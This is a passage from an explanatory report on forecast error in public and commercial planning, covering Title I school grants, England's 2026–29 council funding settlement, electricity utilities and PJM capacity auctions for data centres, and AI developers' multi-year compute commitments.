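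A hold-harmless rule turns random error into upward bias. Suppose a town should receive $100,000 every year, but the measured figure varies around that with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the grant can rise but never fall, the town always receives the highest figure so far, which averages about $112,000 by the fifth year and $115,000 by the tenth. A town entitled to the same amount, but with more accurate data and a standard deviation of only $2,000, gets about $103,000 by the tenth year. If both draw on the same fixed budget, the town with less accurate data gains at the other's expense.

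Hold-harmless rules usually let grants fall, but only gradually. Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor children, lets a district's grant fall by at most 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on its poverty rate. The extra money from an error in a district's favour therefore fades after a few years, but the grant can still fall more slowly than it rises.

If the yearly errors are independent, averaging five years of data cuts a 10 percent error to about 4.5 percent. But the grant then responds more slowly to real change. If a town's need jumps by 10 percent, a three-year average shows only a third of the increase in the first year.

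Title I has both thresholds and a hold-harmless rule, and it relies on survey-based estimates of how many poor children live in each school district. Steed, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, simulated errors of the size expected in those estimates and reran the formula. Districts that lost money lost a total of about $1.06 billion, out of a programme of nearly $12 billion a year. Adding the random noise that statistical agencies can use to protect people's privacy increased the losses by only about $50 million.

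Cui, Gong, Hannig and colleagues (2023) objected to the method in a comment in the same journal, *Science*. They argued that the estimator was inadmissible, meaning that another estimator would be at least as accurate whatever the true values were, and more accurate in some cases. They recommended shrinkage, which moves each district's noisy figure towards a model's prediction based on the other districts. Steed and colleagues published a response.

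The objection matters more for the dollar total than for the comparison. A published estimate already contains error, so a simulation that adds more makes the districts look more varied than they are. That could change how many cross a threshold. But a better estimator would reverse the conclusion about privacy only if it eliminated a twentyfold difference.

### England's settlement for 2026 to 2029

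In England, central government grants to councils now depend partly on population projections. Councils also raise council tax on homes and keep a share of business rates, a tax on commercial property. In February 2026, the government finalised its first multi-year funding settlement in a decade, covering 2026–27 to 2028–29.

Grants to councils had changed piecemeal over the previous 12 years without following changes in population, according to *Fair Funding Review 2.0*, a report by Ogden and Phillips (2025) for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research body. They estimated that applying the government's June 2025 proposals in full at once would have moved £2.1 billion a year from 186 councils to 161 others, and that one council in ten would have lost at least 14 percent of its funding. These shifts reflect new judgements about need as well as old data, so they don't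 isolate the effect of out-of-date figures, but they do show how much allocations can change after a long period without updates.

The new formula assesses each council's need for services, subtracts what it could raise in council tax at a standard rate, and shares out grant accordingly. The UK government's *Government response to the Fair Funding Review 2.0* sets out which parts look ahead:

- **Population.** The formulas for adult social care, for fire services and for general services use local projections by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which start from its 2022 population estimates.
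- **Council tax rates.** The government assumes that rates will rise by the most the rules usually allow without a local referendum, 5 percent a year for councils that provide social care.
- **Number of homes.** The government uses no projection, so a council keeps all the extra council tax from homes built during the three years.

Because a national statistics office makes the population projections, a council has little chance to inflate them.

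Suppose two councils with equal needs share £100 million a year. The ONS projects that the first will grow by 5 percent and the second not at all, so the first gets £51.2 million and the second £48.8 million. If the first doesn't grow, it gets £1.2 million a year too much and the second gets £1.2 million too little. If the government had ignored the projection and the first council had then grown by 5 percent, the first would have got £1.2 million too little and the second £1.2 million too much.

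Ogden and Phillips of the IFS found that past projections were only borderline accurate enough for sharing out money. Without the projections, the tenth of councils with the slowest projected population growth would have received 1.4 percent more in 2028–29, and the tenth with the fastest would have received 1.4 percent less. If the projections prove right, real funding per head would rise by 2.9 percent a year in the slowest-growing areas and 1.7 percent in the fastest-growing, a narrower gap than the 3.4 and 1.2 percent expected without them. If the projections prove wrong, using them could widen the gap between funding and need. Ogden and Phillips called the case for using them "not clear cut".

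The government weights each service by its share of council spending in 2023–24, which amounts to a forecast that the shares won't change. But social care has been taking up more of the budget for years. Shire districts, the lower-tier councils that collect rubbish and run planning, don't provide social care. When Ogden and Phillips extended the trend modestly, these districts' funding rose by 4.4 percent over three years instead of 9.8 percent. The unexamined assumption about weights mattered more for them than the disputed population projections did for most councils.

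#### Phasing and floors

The government is phasing in councils' new allocations over three years. A council receives one-third of its new allocation plus two-thirds of its old one in 2026–27, two-thirds of the new plus one-third of the old in 2027–28, and all of the new one in 2028–29. A council going from £100 million to £85 million would receive £95 million, £90 million and then £85 million.

Funding floors are a kind of hold-harmless rule that limits the losses. The UK government's *Local government finance policy statement 2026-27 to 2028-29* (2025) guarantees most councils 100 percent of their 2025–26 income in cash terms. Most of the councils furthest above their assessed need are guaranteed 95 percent. In one of its worked examples, a council's income would fall from 100 to 96, 90 and 85 over the three years without the floor, and to 96, 95 and 95 with it.

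The government sets the floors on the assumption that councils raise council tax as far as the rules allow. Suppose a council gets £50 million from council tax and £50 million from grants, and the government guarantees its £100 million. If a 5 percent rise in council tax would bring in £2.5 million, the government can cut the council's grant by £2.5 million without breaking the guarantee. Local taxpayers pay for that part of the protection, and inflation reduces the value of the rest.

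Unless the government adds to the total, money spent on floors reduces what is available for councils funded below their assessed need. In the summer 2025 consultation on the reforms, 87 respondents said the government should add to the total. The floors also protect councils' past income whether or not the old system had set it correctly. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Government confirms big redistribution of funding* (2025), more than a third of councils will still be receiving transitional money in 2028–29, and for 41 of them it will make up at least a tenth of core funding. The government has left decisions about their funding after that to a later spending review.

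#### If the projections miss

The government will put new population data into the formulas at the start of each multi-year settlement, which it says will limit any gap between projected and actual populations. These updates correct later grants but not past ones, whereas some governments repay each other once final figures are known. A council that grows faster than projected bears the cost until the next reset. A 2 percent shortfall on a £200 million allocation would be £4 million a year. The council's residents would get reduced services or, within the referendum limits, pay higher council tax. Councils that grow more slowly than projected keep the extra money.

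Councils disagreed about using population projections. Of 440 respondents to the summer 2025 consultation, 38 percent opposed them and 31 percent supported them. In their comments, 91 respondents worried about accuracy. The Local Government Association, responding on behalf of councils in *The Fair Funding Review 2.0*, supported population projections because they reflect changes in the size and make-up of the population. It opposed projecting council tax rates because it objects to any data that assume tax rises.

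The larger complaint was about total funding. The IFS calculated that 43 percent of councils would lose funding in real terms over the three years, including 70 percent of shire districts but only one of the 21 shire counties. In *Consultation on the Provisional Local Government Finance Settlement 2026/27*, the Local Government Association asked for more transitional money from outside the existing budget, so that protecting some councils would not take money from others. A council whose grant rose too little can't easily tell how much of its shortfall comes from a bad projection.

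### Challenging the figures

American local governments can ask the Census Bureau to revise a yearly population estimate through its Population Estimates Challenge Program if they have better data on things like new housing. After a census, they can also ask the Bureau to correct boundary and processing errors, but these corrections don't add people whom the census missed.

Statistical adjustment has not solved that problem. In 1999, the Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act barred the use of sampling to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The ruling did not settle whether the government could use sampling to divide grants, but after the 2000 census the Department of Commerce decided against using the survey-based figures for any purpose that legally requires census data. A state can therefore have no adjusted figure to support a claim, even when the Bureau's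 own survey finds that the census missed 4 percent of its people.

In England, the main way to challenge an allocation is political. The government consults on the settlement every year, and the House of Commons has to approve it. The consultation on the provisional settlement drew 232 responses, and 60 percent opposed the proposed distribution of the main funding, according to the UK government's *Provisional Local Government Finance Settlement 2026-2027 to 2028-2029 consultation summary of responses* (2026). Twenty-eight raised concerns about the population projections. The government kept its distribution and added £740 million to the total, much of it for deprived areas. Ministers found it easier to add money than to change the formula, because any change would have reduced some councils' shares.

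Councils won a concession over one late correction. Some councils pool their business rates and share the gains, and the government changed its assumption about who receives them. The provisional settlement in December 2025 credited all the gains to district councils, but the final one in February gave half to the counties, according to West Oxfordshire District Council's *The Final Local Government Finance Settlement 2026/27-2028/29*. The change cost West Oxfordshire £2.318 million over three years.

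The government created a £116 million grant so that no council would receive less in 2026–27 than the provisional figures had shown. The District Councils' Network (DCN, 2026) credited its members' lobbying for the grant and noted that the government had not committed to continuing it after the first year. National taxpayers therefore paid for the correction in 2026–27, and the affected councils may have to pay for it afterwards.

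Allocations for 2027–28 and 2028–29 can still change. The UK government's *Final Local Government Finance Settlement* states that the government will confirm the figures in those years. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, expects relatively little scope for change in the yearly consultations.

A council that can't balance its budget can ask for Exceptional Financial Support, whatever the cause of the shortfall. Twenty-nine councils needed it to set their budgets for 2025–26. The Local Government Association warns that this support can leave struggling councils with more debt or use up proceeds from asset sales that they would otherwise invest. If a wrong population projection leads a council to need this support, future residents may still be paying for it after the government has corrected the figures.

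## Building electricity supply for forecast demand

An electric utility that builds a power station for customers who never arrive still has the station and the construction debt decades later, whereas England can replace a wrong population projection at its next funding settlement.

### From the forecast to a household bill

In many American states, one company generates the electricity, owns the wires and sells to households, and a state commission sets its prices. A forecast reaches a household's bill in five steps:

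1. The utility forecasts peak demand, the most electricity its customers will use at any one moment, for the next ten or twenty years.
2. It proposes power stations and lines to meet that peak, and the commission reviews the forecast and approves or rejects the proposals.
3. The utility raises money from lenders and shareholders, and builds.
4. The commission adds the cost to the rate base, the total investment on which the utility may earn a return.
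5. The commission sets prices that cover running costs, depreciation and the return.

Suppose a $1 billion plant will last 40 years and the commission allows a return of 8 percent. In the first year, the utility may collect $25 million for depreciation and $80 million as its return. If it sells 20 million megawatt-hours, the plant adds $5.25 to the price of each, and a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours pays $52.50 for the plant that year. If the utility sells only 16 million, the household pays about $65.60.

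The utility earns its return on what it spends, so shareholders gain from a larger plant as long as the commission allows its cost into the rate base. In a 2026 complaint about new transmission lines, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued that utilities profit from building them even if the data centres they are meant to serve never appear.

Forecast errors used to build up slowly, as population or appliances changed. *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting* (Navarro and Knoll, 2026), a paper for the national association of state utility regulators, explains that a single data centre can now request as much power as a town and want it sooner than a utility can build the supply. Many of these requests shrink or disappear, partly because a developer may apply in several places at once. In Texas, the grid operator found that the peak demand of data centres in service averaged 49.8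 percent of what they had originally requested, and that projects ran an average of 180 days late, so it cut its forecast to match. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, instead counts every large request its utilities submit, to get ahead of growth. A planner who does that will build far too much if customers behave as they do in Texas.

### Who pays for an idle plant

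Commissions use two tests to decide whether customers must pay for a plant. Under the prudence test, customers pay if a reasonable utility would have made the same decision with the information it had at the time, even if a sound forecast turned out to be wrong. Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay only for plants that are serving them, however sensible the decision to build them was.

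Suppose the $1 billion plant was a prudent choice, but demand has grown by only half as much as the utility forecast. A commission that applies only the prudence test charges customers for the whole plant. A commission that strictly applies the used-and-useful test allows only $500 million into the rate base, and the utility's shareholders lose the rest. Some commissions compromise by having customers repay the idle half over the plant's life without paying shareholders a return on it. In the first year, customers would pay $12.5 million for the idle half instead of $52.5 million.

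The two tests led to different results in Pennsylvania. In 1967, several utilities jointly planned a group of nuclear plants, and in 1980 they cancelled four of them after growth in demand had slowed. The state commission found that their spending had been prudent and let them recover it from customers. But Pennsylvania's highest court disallowed the charges under a state law that barred charging for plant not yet used and useful. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld that result. Duquesne's shareholders lost about $35 million, roughly 2 percent of the company's investment base, and the court noted that the effect on the company was small. The ruling therefore gives less guidance about losses large enough to threaten a utility's finances.

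The choice of test also affects how much utilities build. By the newsvendor rule, the prudence test alone encourages a utility to build too much. The "used and useful" test encourages it to build too little, or to ask for a higher return on everything it builds.

### When bondholders paid

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of publicly owned utilities in the Pacific Northwest, had no shareholders to absorb a loss. In the 1970s, when regional planners expected electricity demand to double roughly every ten years, it set out to build five nuclear plants. Demand grew much more slowly, and the estimated cost of the plants rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion.

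For the fourth and fifth plants, 88 utilities had signed take-or-pay contracts, which required them to pay even if the plants never ran. The system sold $2.25 billion of bonds backed by those contracts. It cancelled both plants in January 1982, leaving the utilities' customers facing large bills for plants that would never supply them with power. In June 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to sign such contracts. The system lost that source of money and defaulted in the following weeks, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. The bondholders sued, and the cases settled in 1988 for about $753 million, a third of what they had lent.

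The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power in the region, had agreed to cover the public utilities' share of the first three plants. Only one of the three opened, but Bonneville paid the bondholders of all three in full and recovered the money from its power customers. The same organisation, with the same forecasts, therefore left electricity customers with the loss on two of these plants and bondholders with the loss on two others, which Bonneville had not backed.

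### How PJM buys capacity on a forecast

In Ohio, Maryland, New Jersey and several other states, utilities own the wires, while separate companies own most power stations and compete to sell electricity. No commission decides what those companies build. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, instead pays them in advance to be available. It serves about 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

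PJM holds a capacity auction, normally three years ahead, in which owners of power stations offer to keep them available for one year at a stated price. PJM decides how much capacity to buy from its forecast of peak demand, plus a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and every owner whose offer it accepts receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Utilities and other retailers pay the cost and pass it on to their customers.

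A small change in the forecast can therefore cause a large change in cost. Suppose the forecast calls for 100 units, and the grid operator can fill it with offers of $30 or less. Suppliers receive $30 for each unit, for a total of $3,000. If the forecast rises by five units, the operator must also accept an offer of $50. Suppliers then receive $50 for each of the 105 units, for a total of $5,250. The extra five units cost $250, and the original 100 cost $2,000 more.

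If those five units of demand never appear, customers have still paid the higher price for that year. Most of the money goes to the owners of existing plants, and there is no idle plant whose cost a commission could disallow. If the forecast drops the following year, the price may drop too, and anyone who built a plant hoping for high prices would then lose money. When a forecast is too high, customers in PJM pay for the error one year at a time, while investors bear the risk over the rest of the plant's life.

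### What forecast data centres have cost

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates how much data centres have added to the cost of each auction. It does the calculation in the last example with the real offers. It removes the data centres' demand, works out which offers PJM would then have accepted, and compares the total with what PJM actually paid. The company's *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) calls such exercises "sensitivity analyses".

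| Auctions | Total cost | Added by data centres |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| Three auctions, July 2024 to December 2025 | $47.2 billion | $23.1 billion (49%) |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| All four auctions | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

The table counts both existing and forecast data centres, as Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) did for the first three auctions and Utility Dive did for all four. Most of the effect comes from data centres that were not yet running. Utility Dive reported that, for the first three auctions, the monitor attributed $21.3 billion, or 45 percent of the total, to forecast demand beyond that of existing data centres.

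For the first half of 2026, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the total cost of wholesale power at $114.50 per megawatt-hour and estimated that it would have been $103.40 without data centres. If a supplier passed on the whole difference, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more. The estimate counts only data centres' effect on the capacity auctions, not any effect on the price of electricity itself or the cost of new lines.

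These estimates assume that every seller's offer would be the same without data centres. But if data centres had never been expected, owners might have closed more old plants by now, and the price without data centres would have been higher than the monitor's figure. The estimates also depend on which demand the analyst removes. Removing five units of household air conditioning from the example would save the same $2,250. Data centres differ from other demand because they account for the growth. In a June 2026 speech to PJM's board, Maryland's People's Counsel, David Lapp, used PJM's own figures to argue that other demand would be "negative to flat" over the next ten years (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *People's Counsel addresses PJM Board*).

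PJM disputes parts of this account. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM published a rebuttal of an earlier report by the monitor on the July 2024 auction. According to BTW Media, PJM has also cautioned that customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion from the July 2026 auction, because some utilities own power stations or have separate contracts with them. A utility that both buys and sells in the auction gets part of its money back, which reduces its customers' bills but doesn't change how much data centres raised the price.

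A price cap, which grew out of a dispute with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has also limited the cost. The July 2026 auction reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day. PJM said the price would otherwise have been $554.72, according to Techstrong.it. At that price, the same capacity would have cost about $28 billion.

### How far off the forecasts were

In January 2026, PJM lowered its near-term forecast of summer peak demand. Compared with the previous year's forecast, the new one was about 3,700 megawatts lower for 2027 and 4,600 megawatts (2.7 percent) lower for 2029, but 18,600 megawatts higher for 2040 (Mooney 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). PJM attributed much of the near-term cut to stricter vetting of large projects. It now wants firm commitments, such as a signed service or construction agreement, before it counts a large project in the next few years, and it discounts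 more distant projects for their uncertainty.

PJM cut its demand forecast a month too late for the December 2025 auction, which covers the year from June 2027. The auction used the January 2025 forecast and fell 6,517 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. The cut for summer 2027 equaled more than half of that shortfall. Even so, using the newer forecast might not have saved customers anything, because PJM would still have been short and the price would probably have stayed at the cap.

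The first direct comparison with real demand found an error in the other direction. PJM (2026) set its 2025 forecast of large-load demand against what utilities measured that July:

| Zone | Forecast, MW | Actual, MW |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 |

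In these four zones together, actual demand was 8 percent above the forecast. This is weak evidence about the forecasts used in capacity auctions, which are normally made three years ahead and include many data centres that nobody has built yet. PJM made this forecast about six months ahead, when most of the data centres concerned were already running. Still, the result shows that a planner can't assume that every data-centre forecast is too high.

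PJM has also brought in a consultancy, Charles River Associates (2026), to prepare an independent data-centre forecast for 2027 to 2047. The forecast combines information on individual projects with an analysis of the whole market, with its uncertainty made explicit.

### The request to postpone an auction

PJM scheduled its next auction, which covers the year from June 2029, for 9 December 2026. It fixed the quantities at the end of August, but it usually finishes its new forecast in February. Before it did so, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel warned in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that stricter vetting and growing local opposition to data centres could change the large-load forecast after August. PJM (2026) replied that it had already asked federal regulators to let it leave out new large customers that bring no capacity of their own. It expected this change to leave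 out data centres that will not be ready by 2029 too, because they would not promise any capacity.

In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then appealed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*). They wanted data centre companies to pay for the capacity they need through a separate auction. They also warned that FERC might be unable to order refunds or a rerun once PJM had held the planned auction.

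The board's chair, Paula Conboy, answered that PJM had set the date two years earlier, that a late change would disrupt the market, and that buying without data-centre demand could weaken reliability. PJM's lawyers argued that uncertainty about data centres is no different from the other uncertainties PJM handles. But PJM has rewritten its vetting rules specifically for data centres, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The advocates' strongest argument for delay is timing. The new forecast was two or three months away, and they pointed out that PJM would still have two and a half years before the capacity was needed. But if the new forecast leaves PJM short of capacity, the price may still reach the cap, in which case the delay would have saved customers nothing.

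### Large-load tariffs, term by term

State commissions have tried to protect other customers with large-load tariffs, which are special price schedules for very large users such as data centres. The terms vary, but four provide most of the protection, each against a different kind of forecast error.

- **Minimum charge.** The customer pays for a set share of the power it reserved even if it uses less. This covers a customer who arrives but needs less than it said.
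- **Contract length.** The minimum charge applies for a fixed number of years, which covers a customer who would otherwise leave once a better site appeared.
- **Collateral.** The customer provides cash or a bank guarantee, or proves that it is financially sound. This matters if the customer goes bankrupt, because a minimum charge is worth little if nobody can pay it.
- **Exit fee.** A customer that cancels or leaves early pays a lump sum towards the years that remain.

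Many tariffs also let a customer's reserved amount rise in steps over its first few years, and exempt customers below a certain size from the special terms.

Tariffs also improve the forecast, because a customer who has to pay for 85 percent of what it reserves has a good reason to reserve only what it needs. Navarro and Knoll recommend that commissions treat a project with a signed contract and collateral as more certain than one that has only asked to connect, test the forecast against cases where some projects fail, and update it as they learn how many customers arrive.

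### AEP Ohio's 85 percent minimum

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centres when requests outgrew its network, and in May 2024 asked for a special tariff. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data-centre company and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association proposed one settlement. AEP Ohio, the staff of the state's utilities commission, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart proposed another. In July 2025 the commission adopted the settlement backed by AEP Ohio, reasoning that it protects other customers from the cost of underused lines, and ordered the utility to start connecting data centres again (PUCO, 2025).

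Large new data centres must now pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can afford it, and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts, and AEP Ohio charges a hypothetical $10 per kilowatt a month to deliver power, or $120,000 per megawatt a year. The cost of the electricity is separate, because AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't generate it. The lines that serve the data centre cost $12 million a year, which its delivery charges would cover if it used all 100 megawatts, but after the ramp-up it uses only 40.

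| | Data centre pays, per year | Other customers pay, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum charge | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |
| 85 percent minimum | $10.2 million | $1.8 million |

Under the minimum, the data centre pays for 85 megawatts but uses 40, so each megawatt it uses costs it more than twice the normal price. Other customers still pay for the remaining 15 megawatts, unless AEP Ohio finds another user for them.

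If the data centre closes after six years, with six years left on its contract, and the exit fee is three years of minimum charges, it pays $30.6 million of the $61.2 million due for the remaining years. Other customers cover the other $30.6 million, plus the $1.8 million a year that the minimum never covered. If the company is bankrupt, they may get only the collateral AEP Ohio holds.

Requests fell sharply after the tariff took effect. According to Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts in the summer of 2025, about three times New York City's peak demand. By February 2026, the total was 5.6 gigawatts. AEP Ohio says the tariff separated real projects from speculative ones. Some developers may instead have taken real projects to states with easier terms, and the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.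 Either way, AEP Ohio is planning for requests that customers have reason to take seriously.

The manufacturers objected that neither AEP Ohio nor the commission had provided any analysis showing that the minimum was necessary. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cited the association's expert witness, who had testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". It also quoted AEP telling investors that contractual minimums, mainly in Indiana, were raising AEP's revenue. The quotation shows that minimum charges can benefit shareholders, at least until a commission next resets prices and credits the money to other customers. It doesn't show that other customers pay more, and the association gave no calculation to support the figure of several billion dollars.

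### Why paying their own way is not enough

A tariff like AEP Ohio's covers the cost of the wires. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies went further by pledging at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), a post on the Energy Institute Blog by Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why that is difficult.

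A data centre that pays for all the electricity it uses still adds to demand, which raises the price for everyone else. In the auction example, the data centre pays $50 for each of its five units, but the other customers still pay $5,000 instead of $3,000. The extra $2,000 goes to the owners of power stations, so charging the data centre for its own electricity would not return that money to the other customers.

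Borenstein also doubts that policy should always try to undo such price effects. Nobody expects gas exporters to compensate American households for higher gas prices, or owners of electric cars to compensate their neighbours. He allows that data centres may be a special case because their demand is growing so fast.

If policymakers want to protect other customers, the data centre has to add supply as well as demand. In the example, five new units of supply at $30 would bring the price back to its original level. Borenstein considers this promising but complicated, partly because extra demand has little effect on prices in the great majority of hours. The new supply therefore has to be available in the few hours when the grid is short, and a solar farm that produces as much over a year as the data centre uses might not be. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, wants data centres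 either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep their pledge under PJM's current rules.

Paying for new lines has a similar problem. A substation built for one data centre may later serve its neighbours, who would then get it for nothing. A data centre that uses up the spare capacity on an existing line also imposes a cost, because the next customer then has to pay for a new line.

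### Contracts that end before the plant does

Even a strict tariff may cover a much shorter period than the life of the equipment it pays for. Navarro and Knoll identify this mismatch as the most important new uncertainty that tariffs create. If the lines in the AEP Ohio example last 40 years at $12 million a year, they cost $480 million. Twelve years of minimum charges bring in $122 million, about a quarter of that, or less if payments start low during the ramp-up. Because earlier payments are worth more, the charges cover about half of the cost in present value at 7 percent interest. If the data centre leaves when its contract ends, someone else has to pay the rest.

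The lines may find new users, particularly where demand is growing. Other customers would lose most if many data centres left at once, because nobody would be waiting to replace them. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) warned that large losses across the data-centre industry would leave existing customers to pay. Contracts would give little protection in that case, since the companies that signed them may be the ones in trouble. Those companies also have long commitments for chips and buildings, which compete for the same cash. By November 2026, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data centres, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risks after the midterm elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

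### The cost of building too little

Protecting customers from paying for idle power plants can leave them short of power. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts and was still 6,831 short of its reliability requirement. The requirement includes reserves, so the shortfall doesn't mean a blackout, but it leaves less margin if power plants break down during a heatwave.

Brattle's survey valued lost power in Texas at $35,685 per megawatt-hour, which gives a rough idea of what that margin is worth. At the capped price, a megawatt of capacity costs $118,625 a year, so it is worth buying if customers would otherwise go without it for more than about 3.3 hours a year. At the uncapped price, the threshold is 5.7 hours. Using the survey's much lower value for households alone, the threshold at the capped price is about 30 hours. The benefit of a cap has to be weighed against its effect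 on supply, since a lower price gives companies less reason to build.

State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reported that PJM thinks its auctions can't secure enough capacity because they guarantee a price for only one year. An investor in a gas plant needs decades of revenue to recover its cost. Consumer advocates reply that high prices mainly enrich the owners of existing plants, and that data centres should pay for new plants.

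PJM responded by planning a one-time "backstop" purchase of extra capacity. In April 2026 it planned to seek about 14.9 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported, but it later cut the target to about 6.8 gigawatts, the shortfall in its regular auction. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the state's customers could pay up to $562 million over 15 years if PJM bought the full amount at the highest allowed price, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. According to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026), PJM expected to take offers from 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM filed a new version on 29 October, with bidding to open in March 2027, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

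By then utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase might be as small as 630 megawatts, less than a tenth of the earlier target (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If FERC had approved the first version, PJM could have signed long contracts that autumn for capacity that the utilities stopped asking for within weeks. The five-month delay therefore benefited customers considerably, though FERC had ordered it because of how costs were divided, not because of the forecast. If the utilities raise their forecasts again, the delay will have left PJM with five months less to build.

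## Buying computing capacity for forecast AI demand

The companies that fill data centres also have to forecast demand, and theirs grows faster than any utility's. They have to order compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, before they know how many customers will pay for it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

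### Ordering before the revenue exists

A new data centre needs a site with a large power connection, permits, a building and then the chips, which arrive in batches. Investors in one purchase of Google's AI chips for Anthropic expect to pay for them in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Buyers therefore sign contracts long before they use the capacity. Anthropic signed a deal with Microsoft in November 2025 for capacity that starts a year later, and it has signed up for more that starts between 2028 and 2031.

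Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger of this in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His figures were illustrative, but they started from Anthropic's own growth:

1. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.
2. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.
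3. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company that believed this would have to order now. It would buy $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, for five years, or $5 trillion in all.
4. If revenue then came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, Amodei said, no hedge could stop the company from going bankrupt.

If growth arrived a year late, revenue would be $100 billion against a compute bill of $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion. Amodei chose to buy enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions, and to accept that some demand might go unmet.

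His $800 billion case is the weakest, because a company that size could probably sublet some capacity or raise money, and its suppliers would rather renegotiate than lose their largest customer. The year-late case is much harder to survive, because nobody would lend $900 billion a year to cover the shortfall.

Patel objected that this caution didn't fit Amodei's other forecasts. If AI systems will soon match a country of geniuses, as Amodei expects, then $5 trillion of compute to run them would be a bargain. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would produce revenue, which could lag by one or two years, or conceivably five. The reply holds up, because suppliers must be paid on schedule and revenue that arrives two years later can't cover those payments. Amodei also said that some competitors seemed not to understand the risks they were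 taking, though as their rival he is not a neutral judge.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei had said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Under the newsvendor rule, a buyer who stops at the 10th percentile is acting as if an idle unit cost nine times as much as a missing one. That ratio is plausible if idle units can bankrupt the company. But he also told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to serve fairly strong growth. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic buys as much capacity as it can while still being able to meet its obligations in the 10th-percentile scenario.

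### How much developers have committed

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI compute at their full stated value, including those that state only a maximum.

| Buyer | Signed contracts, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion |
| Meta | $65.2 billion |

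A count of contracts leaves out the data centres that companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google build for themselves, so it is a poor guide to their total spending. It is more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute.

The best evidence on Anthropic comes from its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared in October, and two amendments in November updated its figures. EconoTimes reported that the second amendment put purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The total is higher than AIStockWire's, probably because it also covers leases and infrastructure.

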